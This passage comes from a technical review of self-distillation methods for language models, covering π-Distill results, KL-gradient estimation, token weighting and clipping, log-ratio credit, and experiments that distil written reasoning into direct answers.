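| π-Distill, both objectives ($\alpha$ = 0.5) | 41.1 | 30.6 |
| π-Distill, teacher objective only ($\alpha$ = 1) | 44.1 | 29.7 |

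All three versions of π-Distill beat the method that had access to the larger model's reasoning. The differences between the three are less reliable, since the standard deviation for joint training on travel planning was 7.2 points. In the student-text version, the teacher shares the student's current weights, so it changes as the student trains. This didn't ruin the training, perhaps because the reward continued to favour successful attempts.

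Training only the teacher objective produced the best travel plans, even though the model was scored without its privileged information. That objective does not directly train the student, so the improvement must have carried over through the weights that the teacher and student share. The same effect makes a moving teacher unstable when there is no reward.

The case for training the teacher is strongest when the privileged information initially hurts performance. On travel planning, the hints at first lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's success. Training only the student gained almost nothing from them, while training the teacher made them helpful. Training only the student was enough when the teacher could already use the information and its predictions were close to the student's.

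The reward does not always prevent collapse. On the customer service task, when the context contained only tool names and training used only the teacher objective, the divergence between the two sets of predictions soon fell almost to zero. The teacher had learned to ignore its context, and the model did worse than with the reward alone. This happened even with $\beta$ = 0, so the penalty can't have been the only cause. Alternating updates also tended to make the teacher and student collapse onto each other.

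Joint training was the most dependable choice, coming last in only one of 16 combinations of model, task and context. Penaloza and colleagues introduced the teacher objective gradually, raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.5 over 15 epochs. A positive $\beta$ usually helped when the teacher was learning. Measuring the teacher's penalty against the original model instead of the current student worsened training and sometimes made it collapse. This is compatible with the success of frozen teachers elsewhere, because a frozen teacher is the target the student should reach, while the original model in this penalty holds back a teacher that has to change to earn more reward.

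### The gradient through the sampled text

When the student writes the text, its weights affect the loss by one more route. A change in the weights alters the student's predictions on a given text, but it also alters which texts the student writes. Let $Q$ and $P$ be the student's and teacher's distributions over whole answers, and $D_t$ the reverse KL at position $t$. With the teacher held constant, the gradient of the whole-answer divergence is

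$$\nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}\Big[\sum_t\nabla_\theta D_t+\sum_t D_t\,\nabla_\theta\log Q(y_{<t}\mid x)\Big].$$

The first sum improves the student's predictions at each position and treats the preceding text as given. The second sum makes the student less likely to write openings after which it and the teacher disagree. Most on-policy code holds the sampled answer constant, which keeps the first sum and drops the second. Off-policy training with a frozen teacher never has the second sum, because the student's weights don't affect the text.

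The two updates can lead to different students. Suppose the teacher and student both open an answer with A or B with probability 0.5 each. They agree completely after A, but after B they differ by 2 nats that training cannot remove. The per-position update doesn't change the student's probabilities for the first word, since the models already agree on it. Minimising the whole-answer divergence makes the student's probability of each opening proportional to $0.5\,e^{-D}$, where $D$ is the later disagreement, and so cuts B from 0.5 to 0.12. If the student could match the teacher after B, the second sum would vanish and both updates would have the same optimum.

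Avoiding B is an improvement if B is a mistake. But if B is a sound method that differs from the one in the teacher's reference solution, the student abandons it for no good reason. The second sum can also favour short answers, because each additional token adds a divergence of zero or more to the total.

The main practical objection to including the second sum is that its estimate is noisy. Sampling a token is a discrete choice, so ordinary backpropagation can't pass through it. Instead, the code has to multiply the gradient of each token's log-probability by the total divergence over all later tokens, which may number in the thousands. Hübotter and colleagues tried including the second sum and found that it added complexity without a measurable gain. In π-Distill, where the teacher writes the text, Penaloza and colleagues keep an equivalent term for the teacher by subtracting the divergence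 of the whole attempt from the attempt's reward.

Dropping the second sum is safe only if the code computes the first one properly. With the full distribution, or a long list of likely tokens, automatic differentiation handles this. With the cheaper estimate that uses only the sampled token, $\log q(y_t)-\log p(y_t)$, it does not. Differentiating that expression with the token and teacher held constant gives $\nabla_\theta\log q(y_t)$, which no longer depends on the teacher and averages to zero over the student's samples. The loss reported during the run would be a correct estimate of the divergence, but the student would learn nothing except noise. The correct update multiplies this gradient by the log-ratio, held constant:

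$$\mathrm{sg}\Big(\log\frac{q(y_t)}{p(y_t)}\Big)\,\nabla_\theta\log q(y_t).$$

This has the form of a standard reinforcement-learning update, with $\log p(y_t)-\log q(y_t)$ replacing the usual measure of how good a token was. Hübotter and colleagues point out that existing reinforcement-learning code therefore needs only this substitution.

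## Weighting tokens and examples

Even without explicit weights, the way a distillation loss combines tokens determines how much each answer counts. Suppose a batch contains one answer of 100 tokens and one of 900, with similar divergences per token. Summing or averaging over all 1,000 tokens gives the long answer 90% of the weight. Averaging within each answer first, then across the two answers, gives each answer half the weight, so a token in the short answer counts nine times as much as one in the long answer.

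Zhao and colleagues write their loss as an average over the tokens within each answer. According to Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Teacher Tokens Reliable?*, the training code for the same method pools the tokens of all answers. The two calculations agree only if all answers have the same length. The code also splits each batch into pieces to save memory, averages the loss within each piece, and then averages those results, so a token's weight depends on which other answers are in its piece.

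### A few tokens can dominate

Even within one answer, equal weights don't mean equal influence. These are invented divergences for an answer of eight tokens:

| Token | So | the | derivative | is | 6 | x | + | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence | 1.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Share of total | 76% | 5% | 10% | 2% | 5% | 1% | 1% | 0.5% |

Three quarters of the loss comes from a word that could be dropped without changing the mathematics. Real divergences are skewed in the same direction. Zhao and colleagues sorted tokens into mathematical terms, words of style such as "so" and "then", and everything else. With a student in direct-response mode and a teacher in thinking mode, style words had an average divergence of 0.85 and mathematical terms 0.14 in a 1.7-billion-parameter model. In an 8-billion one, the averages were 0.79 and 0.06. (Words of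 doubt such as "maybe" are also on the style list, and they may matter for reasoning.)

The problem also occurs in programming. *Dense Supervision but Sparse Guidance* examined the token with the greatest disagreement in attempts at programming problems. In 45% to 71% of cases, that token was unrelated to the program's logic (for example, it was part of a comment). It was judged the main cause of failure in only 1.1% to 8.9% of cases.

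The updates are less uneven than the shares of the divergence, however. If there are only two possible tokens and the teacher gives its preferred one a probability of 0.9, the student gives that token 0.12 when the divergence is 1.60 and 0.72 when it is 0.10. The forward-KL gradients on the token's logit are then 0.78 and 0.18 in size, so they differ by a factor of about four, while the divergences differ by a factor of sixteen.

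### Clipping and loss windows

To limit the influence of style words, Zhao and colleagues cap each vocabulary entry's contribution to the divergence. With forward KL, the loss at position $t$ becomes

$$\ell_t=\sum_v\min\Big(p_t(v)\log\frac{p_t(v)}{q_t(v)},\;\tau\Big).$$

Liu and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.05, as did *Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*. Zhao and colleagues found that clipping kept accuracy from falling when they trained their smallest model, but they showed this only as a curve and did not tune $\tau$.

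Besides shrinking large disagreements, clipping with this formula can move the student away from its teacher. In the addition example, where the teacher gives 6 a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.5, the two terms of the divergence are 0.529 for 6 and −0.161 for 5. Clipping replaces the first with the constant 0.05, which has no gradient. The second term still has a gradient, and training reduces that term by making the student more likely to write 5, and so less likely to write 6. With a teacher probability of 0.9, this happens whenever the student's probability for 6 is below about 0.85.

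A safer cap multiplies the whole divergence $D_t$ at a position by $\min(1,\tau/D_t)$ and holds this factor constant during the update. This limits the position's contribution without changing the direction of its gradient. A cap of 0.20 reduces the share of "So" in the eight-token example from 76% to 29%.

Another way to limit the loss is to compute it only on the start of an answer. Zhao and colleagues stop the student after 1,024 tokens, which also saves compute. They argue that the student learns less from later tokens because a long partial answer already makes them predictable. Raising the limit to 4,096 tokens brought no consistent improvement on two competitions, though again they give only curves. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* lets attempts finish to identify the failures, then averages the loss over only the first $K$ tokens of each failed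 attempt.

*VASPO* (2026), however, found that divergence was high at the start, fell through the middle and rose again at the end. A window over only the opening tokens leaves out that final rise, which may occur just because the teacher has the answer in its context and is already predicting it.

### Weighting by position or uncertainty

Liu and colleagues keep the opening window but give its early tokens less weight. For token $t$ of an answer with $L$ tokens, the weight is

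$$w_t=w_{\min}+(1-w_{\min})\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{(t-0.5)/L-m}{s}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Their default values are $w_{\min}=0.25$, $m=0.30$ and $s=0.10$. In the eight-token example, "So" gets a weight of 0.31 and the digit 6 gets 0.95, which reduces the share of "So" to 58%.

The evidence for this schedule comes from a test on attempts that had reached the right answer. The researchers found positions where the teacher, which knew the answer, was undecided between several tokens. They inserted each of those tokens and let the student continue without the answer. If the continuations mostly failed, they called the position unreliable. Unreliable positions tended to come early. The probability that a random unreliable position came before a random reliable one (the AUC) was 0.83. When measures of the teacher's uncertainty were used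 to identify unreliable positions instead, the AUC was at most 0.57, where 0.5 is guessing. But there were only 8 unreliable positions and 271 reliable ones, and the 95% interval for the AUC based on position runs from 0.66 to 0.95.

They also tested a scheme that uses the teacher's entropy. It trains with reverse KL and adds forward KL where the teacher is uncertain:

$$\ell_t=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_t\|p_t)+\mathbf 1[H(p_t)>h]\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t\|q_t).$$

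Here $H(p_t)$ is the teacher's entropy and $h$ a threshold. The aim is to preserve a range of reasonable continuations where reverse KL might settle on one. The results below are average accuracies for a 4-billion-parameter model on four sets of mathematics problems:

| Weighting | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 95.3 | 75.2 | 66.7 | 43.9 |
| By position, default | 95.3 | 76.2 | 67.8 | 43.3 |
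| By position, steeper | 95.5 | 75.2 | 67.6 | 45.4 |
| By teacher's entropy | 95.3 | 73.6 | 65.7 | 41.9 |

The default position weights gained an average of 0.4 points over the four sets, and they gained 0.4 and 0.5 on two other models. Only evaluation was repeated with different seeds, so variation between training runs could explain gains this small. The default also averages over tokens within each answer instead of pooling all tokens, and on AIME 2024 the one-point gain appeared only when both changes were combined. The reliability test measured position in complete answers, but training cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, so a token near the end of a training answer can be early in a full solution.

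The poor result for entropy weighting may reflect the direction of the KL divergence more than entropy. The equally weighted baseline used forward KL everywhere, and Zhao and colleagues found that direction alone made a large difference. Their smallest model rose from 36.7% to 43.9% on AIME 2025 after 50 steps of forward KL, but only to 37.5% with reverse KL.

Some schemes drop most tokens. *1% of Tokens Can Be Enough* (2026) selects positions where the teacher's guidance is strong compared with the noise from sampling a single token. In some settings, training on 0.1% to 1% of tokens worked as well as or better than training on all of them.

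Any such scheme needs a comparison with random selection. *DIAL-OPD* (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter student with a 4-billion-parameter teacher and reached 30.2% accuracy using every token. Training on a random 80% of each answer's tokens raised accuracy to 38.4%, and every random share from 40% to 90% beat training on all of them. So even if a selection rule beats full training by eight points, the tokens it keeps may be no more useful than randomly chosen ones.

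### The log-ratio as token credit

The schemes so far decide how strongly the student should imitate its teacher at each token. Other methods reward each token $y_t$ that the student wrote by the log-ratio of its prompted to its unprompted probability:

$$u_t=\log\frac{p(y_t\mid c,x,y_{<t})}{q(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

In the addition example, writing 6 earns ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 and writing 5 earns ln(0.1/0.5) = −1.61.

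Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information*, point out what this quantity measures. Pointwise mutual information compares how often two things occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. By Bayes' rule,

$$u_t=\log P(c\mid x,y_{\le t})-\log P(c\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

so a token earns credit if it makes the context easier to guess. This is exact only if the student's prediction equals the average of the teacher's predictions over contexts. Where it holds, the credits for an answer add up to $\log P(c\mid x,y)-\log P(c\mid x)$, which is how much the whole answer reveals about the reference solution. A correct answer by another method may reveal very little.

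Shen and colleagues combine the log-ratio with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to each problem. GRPO gives every token of an answer the same credit $A$, which depends on how the answer's reward compares with the group's average. Adding $\lambda u_t$, where $\lambda$ sets its strength, gives each token its own credit. This can change the best policy, because the log-ratios add up to different totals for different answers to the same problem. Shen and colleagues conclude that the best policy stays the same because the sum telescopes, but telescoping doesn't make the totals equal.

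They argue that the log-ratio has the wrong sign for difficult mathematics. A teacher that knows the solution favours words that follow once the solution is known and disfavours words with which a solver reconsiders, so imitation discourages the search that an unaided student needs. Their method therefore reverses the signal:

$$A_t=A-\lambda\,\varphi(u_t),\qquad \varphi(u)=\tfrac12\big[\log(1+e^u)-\log 2\big].$$

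The bonus for a token the teacher disfavours can't exceed $\frac12\log 2$, or about 0.35, while the penalty for a token it favours can keep growing. The method switches the extra term off when the teacher's median entropy falls below 93% of its initial value, and back on when the entropy recovers.

These are the average accuracies on five mathematics tests, each from the best saved version of the model:

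| Model | Reward only | With log-ratio | With reversed signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 51.3 | 45.9 | 62.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.4 | 30.6 | 65.7 |
| Qwen3 30B | 59.1 | 34.5 | 66.8 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 43.0 | 41.1 | 48.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 64.1 | 62.6 | 66.2 |

Reversing the sign isn't enough on its own. On the 4-billion-parameter model, keeping the reversed sign but replacing $\varphi(u)$ with the plain log-ratio $u$ gave 49.5%, less than the reward alone. The replacement also made the signal stronger, since $\varphi(u)$ is about $u/4$ near zero. Without the switch, the same model peaked at 60.6% and later collapsed.

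Reversal is also wrong for some tokens. In the addition example, it penalises the correct 6 by 0.17 and rewards the wrong 5 by 0.26, before multiplying by $\lambda$. The reward for correct answers has to outweigh such errors.

### Do the teacher's preferred tokens help?

Both signs of the log-ratio rest on an assumption about how the teacher's preferences relate to success. Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value*, give a case in which a log-ratio does measure a token's usefulness. Let $q_1(v)$ be the probability of token $v$ among attempts that will succeed, and $q_0(v)$ its probability among attempts that will fail. If $P$ is the chance of success before the token and $P_v$ the chance after it, then

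$$\log\frac{q_1(v)}{q_0(v)}=\log\frac{P_v}{1-P_v}-\log\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

Tokens that raise the chance of success get positive scores. But a model with a solution in its prompt doesn't necessarily predict what successful attempts look like, so the relation between scores and success needs testing.

Nguyen and colleagues tested it on a 20-billion-parameter model and problems from AIME 2025. For each attempt, another model wrote a helpful explanation and a plausible but wrong one, and the score compared each token's probability under the two. Averaged over an attempt, the score ranked correct attempts above incorrect ones with an AUC of 0.505, no better than guessing. Explanations written for a different attempt at the same problem didn't reliably help. A separate judge model, given the same material, picked the better attempt about 94% of the time, so the material contained enough information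 to compare attempts, but the token probabilities did not capture it.

The simpler log-ratio, which uses only the helpful explanation, averaged −0.033 on correct attempts and −0.050 on incorrect ones. The expected log-ratio on the student's own tokens is minus the reverse KL, so it can't be positive, and a negative average doesn't indicate bad reasoning. Only the small difference between the two averages is informative.

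Adding the two-explanation score to training lowered accuracy from 64.2% with the outcome reward alone to between 24.2% and 33.9% across five ways of adding it. On biology questions, by contrast, an 8-billion-parameter model had AUCs of 0.924 in direct-response mode and 0.813 in thinking mode when its teacher saw the correct answer. Distillation raised its accuracy from 31.5% to 58.3% in direct-response mode and from 26.3% to 54.3% in thinking mode. The model, context and training method all differed from those in the AIME experiment, so two cases can't establish that the AUC predicts success. But the AUC takes little compute to calculate from attempts a developer already has.

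These results do not explain why reversing the score's sign helps, since a score unrelated to correctness is no more informative with its sign changed. The gains that Shen and colleagues saw may come from protecting long deliberation in general rather than from identifying useful tokens.

*Self-Distillation Zero* (He, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) offers more encouraging evidence. The teacher is given the student's whole attempt and a phrase that depends on whether the attempt was correct. In 200 attempts, the divergence between teacher and student was concentrated on a few tokens when the attempt was wrong and spread more evenly when it was right. In one example, the teacher assigned lower probability to the student's tokens in a faulty symmetry argument and higher probability to tokens from a correct argument using coordinates.

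This concentration would be expected if the teacher could locate mistakes, but it doesn't prove that the teacher can. The phrase is an instruction for the teacher to start over after a wrong answer and rephrase a correct one, and that difference alone could produce different patterns. The programming results above also show that divergence can concentrate on comments. A more direct test is to mark the mistaken steps and compare the divergence there with that elsewhere. *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) did this for 16 kinds of context and found that the difference helped predict how well training would work.

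*Le Critique* (2026) avoids the assumption by giving the privileged information to a separate model that estimates the chance of success. The student still learns from the outcome reward, and the estimates only make its updates less noisy.

### Choosing and mixing examples

Developers can also weight whole examples, for instance by keeping only the teacher outputs that reach the correct final answer. The student then learns the teacher's distribution conditional on a correct answer. If the teacher gets a question right in 60% of its runs, a student that perfectly matched the filtered outputs would always get it right, so filtering can make the student more accurate than its teacher. Filtering requires an answer key, and it keeps outputs that reach the correct answer through bad reasoning.

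Filtering out wrong answers also shifts weight toward easy questions. If the teacher answers each question ten times and gets nine right on an easy question and one right on a hard one, the easy question gets nine times the weight. Keeping the same number of answers per question avoids this. He et al. kept only correct revisions when preparing their teacher and report that this filter was important.

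Without an answer key, examples can be filtered by whether the teacher's answers agree. Liu and colleagues cite GATES, a method that uses privileged distillation only where several of the teacher's answers agree. This filter removes random mistakes but not mistakes that the answers share. It also removes little if the teacher's prompt contains the final answer, because the teacher's answers will then agree anyway.

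A problem that the student always or never solves provides no contrast between good and bad attempts. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* shows the teacher one of the student's correct attempts and trains on a failed one. It weights each problem by $4\hat p(1-\hat p)$, where $\hat p$ is the share of attempts that succeed. The weight is 1 when half succeed, 0.44 when one in eight does, and 0 when all or none do. With eight attempts, a problem that the student solves 10% of the time has a 43% chance of yielding no correct attempts and getting a weight of 0. The whole method averaged 65.6% on three competitions with an 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 64.0% for GRPO, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weight.

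Mixing in ordinary data, as Kujanpää and colleagues did in their document experiments, protects abilities that the context doesn't concern. If $m$ is the share of ordinary data and $p_0$ the original model, the total loss is

$$(1-m)\,L_{\text{context}}+m\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_0\,\|\,p_\theta).$$

The second term's gradient is zero at first and becomes nonzero only as the student drifts. Kujanpää and colleagues also changed the number and quality of the practice questions, so their result doesn't isolate the effect of mixing.

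Whether each kind of data gets its intended share of the weight also depends on how the loss averages tokens. Suppose answers about documents average 50 tokens, ordinary answers average 450, and a batch contains equal numbers of each. The ordinary answers then get 90% of the weight if the loss is averaged over all tokens in the batch, but half if it is averaged within each answer first.

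## Training a model to answer without written reasoning

When the context is a rationale, training needs questions but no documents, instructions or worked solutions. The basic procedure has four steps:

1. The model answers a question with written reasoning, which produces a rationale and a final answer.
2. The developer drops answers that are probably wrong, using an answer key or the agreement between several samples.
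3. The student receives the question without the rationale, or without part of it.
4. Training moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's on the remaining text.

If the student is trained on only the teacher's final answer, it learns to give that answer immediately. In on-policy training, however, the student's output can be any length and can include new reasoning. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore define "no-think" use in *Learning from Think-Mode Advantage via On-Policy Distillation* as answering without the teacher's rationale, with no limit on the answer's length. A student can meet this definition and still write out a lot of reasoning, so the length of its answers matters as much as their accuracy.

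### The addition experiment

Snell and colleagues trained T5-small, one of the smallest models in Google's T5 family, to add 8-digit numbers without writing out the steps. They first made a teacher by fine-tuning the same model on 500 sums with every step written out. The teacher solved 93% of 8-digit sums by writing out its steps. The distilled student solved 95% of unseen sums directly, using an eighth of the tokens. Its small lead over the teacher could be chance, or the student may have averaged out some of the teacher's random errors.

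Two baselines also learned from both written steps and direct answers. A model trained first on the steps and then on the answers reached 72%, and one trained on both together reached 61%. Snell and colleagues say the baselines used the same amount of training data. If that means the same 500 worked sums, part of the student's advantage came from practising on many more sums, which the teacher could answer without human labels. That would help on tasks where correct answers are expensive to collect, but a calculator can generate them for sums.

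The training and test sums both had at most eight digits, so the experiment doesn't show whether the student could add longer numbers.

Snell and colleagues got much worse results when they repeated the experiment with a larger model, the 11-billion-parameter one from their work on task instructions. The teacher solved 97% of sums with written reasoning, but the student's accuracy on 8-digit addition without it rose only from 1% to 17%. Model size probably doesn't explain the gap, because the small student trained for 1,000 passes over its data, while the large one made three passes over 10,000 sums mixed with 65,536 examples of other tasks. The mixture preserved the model's performance on those other tasks, with a score of 57 before training and 58 after.

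The large student also improved on simple word problems, such as how many turkeys two people have together if one has 7 and the other has 2. Its accuracy rose from 17% to 30%, although it had trained only on bare sums. Some of what it learned evidently transferred, but if most of the problems had numbers this small, they required little of the carrying across many digits that the written steps were for.

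### Which prompting methods could be distilled

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, tried the same idea on four prompting methods with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Their title borrows psychologists' terms for quick, automatic thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). The four methods were:

- Rephrase and Respond, in which the model rewrites the question in more detail and then answers its own version;
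- System 2 Attention, in which it rewrites the question to remove irrelevant or biased material, such as a user's wrong guess, and then answers;
- Branch-Solve-Merge, in which it compares two replies to a user by listing criteria, scoring the replies on each one separately and combining the scores;
- chain of thought, in which it works through a problem step by step.

The researchers discarded the intermediate text and fine-tuned the model on the final outputs as hard labels. They had no answer key, so they filtered the outputs by consistency. For most tasks, they took the majority answer from several samples. For comparisons of two replies, they kept a verdict only if it stayed the same when the order of the replies was reversed. The figures below are percentages of correct answers, except for Branch-Solve-Merge, where they measure agreement with human judges.

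| Method and task | Direct answer | With intermediate text | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase and Respond, joining the last letters of words | 30.0 | 44.5 | 98.0 |
| Rephrase and Respond, tracking coin flips | 56.1 | 77.2 | 75.7 |
| System 2 Attention, trivia with biased hints | 51.6 | 76.0 | 81.3 |
| Branch-Solve-Merge, comparing replies | 32.0 | 49.1 | 58.4 |
| Chain of thought, GSM8K | 7.6 | 52.8 | 7.1 |

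The first four rows are successes. The clearest is Branch-Solve-Merge, where the teacher wrote about 2,100 tokens per comparison and the student wrote four, too few to contain any reasoning steps. The coin-flip result is less certain because the student's answers averaged 50 tokens for a yes-or-no question, so they may still have contained some reasoning.

On the last-letter task, the student scored more than 50 points higher than its teacher, and much of that gap came from the majority-vote filter. Without the filter, the student reached 87.5%. When Yu and colleagues applied the same filter to the model's direct answers and trained on those, accuracy still rose from 30.0% to 69.5%, so more than half of the gain on this task was possible without rephrasing.

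Distilling chain of thought failed on GSM8K. The distilled model wrote 18 tokens per problem and did no better than the original model did when answering directly. Too little training probably doesn't explain the failure, since this run lasted 5,000 steps and the last-letter run only three.

A more likely explanation is that the intermediate text gives a different kind of help in each task. Rephrasing a coin-flip question adds much the same clarification every time, which is in effect a fixed context, whereas a GSM8K rationale contains a different calculation for each problem. Yu and colleagues found that adding a fixed sentence such as "Flip means reverse" to the coin-flip question raised direct accuracy from 56.1% to 66.8%, about half the gain from rephrasing.

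The need for a new calculation on each problem can't fully explain the GSM8K result, because the addition student also had to do one for each sum. But every sum uses the same procedure, and the supply of sums is practically unlimited. Yu and colleagues had 7,461 word problems that needed many different procedures, and 43% of the majority answers they trained on were wrong. They also removed all the reasoning steps at once, and other researchers have had more success removing them gradually. The GSM8K result is strong evidence against this training method, but weaker evidence that the model couldn't have learned the task another way.

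### Hiding part of the rationale

Kalwar, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Masked Self-Distillation*, varied how much of the rationale the student had to do without. They used Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The teacher was the frozen model in thinking mode, and the student was the same model in direct-response mode. The teacher first solved each training problem, and the researchers kept only the problems it got right. If $z$ is the teacher's rationale for question $x$, with $m$ tokens, and $\alpha$ is the fraction to hide, the loss is

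$$L_\alpha(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim q_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\;\|\;p(\cdot\mid x,z_{\le\alpha m},y_{<t})\big).$$

The teacher scores the student's text $y$ after the first $\alpha m$ tokens of the teacher's own rationale. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, the teacher is halfway through the rationale and assigns high probability to the second half, so the student learns to start there. If $\alpha$ is 1, the rationale is complete, and the teacher assigns high probability only to text that would follow it. If $\alpha$ is 0, nothing is hidden from the student, and the teacher and student differ only in their mode.

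Kalwar and colleagues trained some models on GSM8K and others on graph colouring, where the task is to colour each point of a network so that no two connected points match. The training graphs had ten points and 18 connections, and needed a minimum of three or four colours. The graphs in two harder test sets also had ten points, but they had 30 connections and needed a minimum of six colours. In one set the connections were spread fairly evenly, and in the other a few points had many of them. Training took 200 steps.

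These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter model, averaged over three seeds. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers, with the average number of tokens in brackets. The GSM8K column is for models trained on GSM8K, and the other columns are for models trained on graph colouring.

| Hidden share | GSM8K | Graphs like the training set | Harder graphs, even | Harder graphs, hubs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
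| Untrained, direct-response mode | 86.1 (258) | 29.2 (1,576) | 13.7 (1,254) | 18.4 (1,566) |
| None | 93.5 (1,061) | 92.3 (6,369) | 46.7 (12,439) | 65.7 (10,186) |
| 30% | 92.7 (1,961) | 95.8 (4,112) | 71.1 (9,384) | 87.3 (5,942) |
| 50% | 92.8 (1,536) | 97.0 (3,772) | 75.5 (7,986) | 89.9 (5,410) |
| 70% | 92.9 (1,124) | 97.5 (3,274) | 79.5 (6,906) | 88.3 (5,185) |
| All | 91.4 (302) | 11.5 (67) | 10.5 (66) | 10.6 (115) |
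| Teacher, thinking mode | 94.2 (2,332) | 91.9 (6,185) | 45.4 (15,489) | 62.1 (12,134) |

With the whole rationale hidden, the student came within three points of its teacher on GSM8K, using about an eighth of the tokens. Training added 5.3 points to a model that hardly needed a long rationale for these problems, since the untrained model in direct-response mode already scored 86.1% with even fewer tokens. The answer to a GSM8K problem is a single number, so most of the 302 tokens are presumably a short worked solution. Yu and colleagues' distilled model wrote 18 tokens and scored 7.1%, and the difference may be due as much to these written steps as to the newer model.

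The gain also didn't extend to harder mathematics. With the whole rationale hidden, the same student scored 74.1% on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, while the untrained direct-response mode scored 75.2%. On AIME 2025, the student scored 17.8% and the untrained mode scored 18.9%.

Hiding everything made the model worse at graph colouring than it was before training. This is probably because the teacher writes only the list of colours after reasoning about a graph, whereas it still explains the solution after reasoning about a word problem. The student learned to write only the list, in 67 tokens, and lost the roughly 1,500 tokens of working that the untrained model wrote in direct-response mode. The 8-billion-parameter model's score also fell, from 33.2% to 22.1%.

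Hiding 30% to 70% of the rationale gave much better results. On graphs like those in training, these students beat the teacher while using between half and two thirds as many tokens. On the harder graphs, they beat it by 25 to 34 points. The 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern with smaller margins. With half of the rationale hidden, it scored 85.6% and 93.3% on the two harder sets, compared with 64.4% and 81.5% for its teacher.

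A student can do much better than the frozen teacher partly because the teacher had part of a successful rationale in its prompt during training. For the results in the table, the teacher started each problem from nothing, so its test score understates how good a guide it was. The students may also have learned to avoid overly long reasoning. On the graphs with hubs, the teacher's answers fell into a short group and a very long group, with a median of about 10,000 tokens. The answers of students trained with 30% to 70% hidden mostly formed one group with a median of about 3,000. If many of the teacher's failures came from the very long answers, a student that settles on a solution sooner would avoid them.

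The benefit depends on the task. In Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target, partial hiding matched the teacher's accuracy but saved only a few hundred tokens. On puzzles with more numbers than those in training, the students wrote more than their teacher. On AIME 2025, the best student trained on GSM8K scored 54.4%, compared with the teacher's 61.1%.

### Fine-tuning compared with reverse KL

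Kalwar and colleagues also trained the 4-billion-parameter model by ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's text after cutting off the hidden part. These are the percentages of correct answers after training on graph colouring:

| Hidden share and training | Graphs like the training set | Harder graphs, even | Harder graphs, hubs | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, fine-tuning | 88.7 | 11.4 | 26.2 | 0.0 |
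| All, reverse KL | 11.5 | 10.5 | 10.6 | 87.0 |
| 70%, fine-tuning | 94.2 | 52.7 | 72.1 | 68.5 |
| 70%, reverse KL | 97.5 | 79.5 | 88.3 | 87.7 |
| None, fine-tuning | 95.4 | 55.9 | 70.1 | 84.8 |
| None, reverse KL | 92.3 | 46.7 | 65.7 | 92.6 |

In the top row, the network learned to colour 88.7% of graphs like those in training in 68 tokens, which left no room for written steps. At least for such graphs, this contradicts Kalwar and colleagues' conclusion that a model can't fully internalise the reasoning for graph colouring. They drew that conclusion because the same network failed when trained using reverse KL with everything hidden.

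However, this student had learned only a narrow skill. Its accuracy fell to 11.4% on graphs of the same size with more connections, so it had probably learned regularities of sparse graphs instead of a general method for colouring. On GSM8K, it wrote until it reached the 32,000-token limit and got nothing right. The student trained with reverse KL still scored 87.0% on GSM8K, about the same as the untrained model in direct-response mode. But it had not learned to colour graphs, and keeping old abilities is easier for a student that has learned very little.

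The amount of training also differed greatly between the two methods. Fine-tuning ran for 30,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, and reverse KL ran for 200 steps at a tenth of that rate. With 16 examples per step, fine-tuning made at least 48 passes over the training set. The reverse-KL student answered 3,200 questions, eight times each. Either the longer training or the higher learning rate could explain why the fine-tuned student learned the task so well and lost so much of its other ability. In the experiments by Piskorz and colleagues, the learning rate affected forgetting far more than the choice of text did. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have to compare fine-tuned and reverse-KL students after equal amounts of training.

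But more training might not have helped the reverse-KL student, since Kalwar and colleagues report that their runs had converged. Two problems could have held it back. First, reverse KL barely raises the probability of a token that the student rates as very unlikely. Second, a graph usually has many valid colourings, because swapping two colours everywhere gives another, but the teacher's rationale contains only one. As in the earlier example with French and German prompts, a teacher that scores student text may therefore give high probability to colours that conflict with those already in the text, whereas teacher text is consistent throughout. The addition student had neither problem, because it trained on teacher text and each sum has only one answer.

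Ren and colleagues address the same kind of mismatch in mathematics and programming. As in Kalwar and colleagues' version with everything hidden, the teacher is given its complete rationale while it scores several of the student's attempts at one problem, but the loss is forward KL. A correct attempt can take a different route from the rationale, so the method gives an attempt more weight if the teacher's stored answer earned a higher reward than the student's, and less weight if the teacher disagrees with the attempt over long stretches. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, this weighting raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 29.0% to 32.0%. Weighting by disagreement alone did worse than equal weights, perhaps because it favours attempts from which the student has little left to learn.

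### Internalisation or a change of mode

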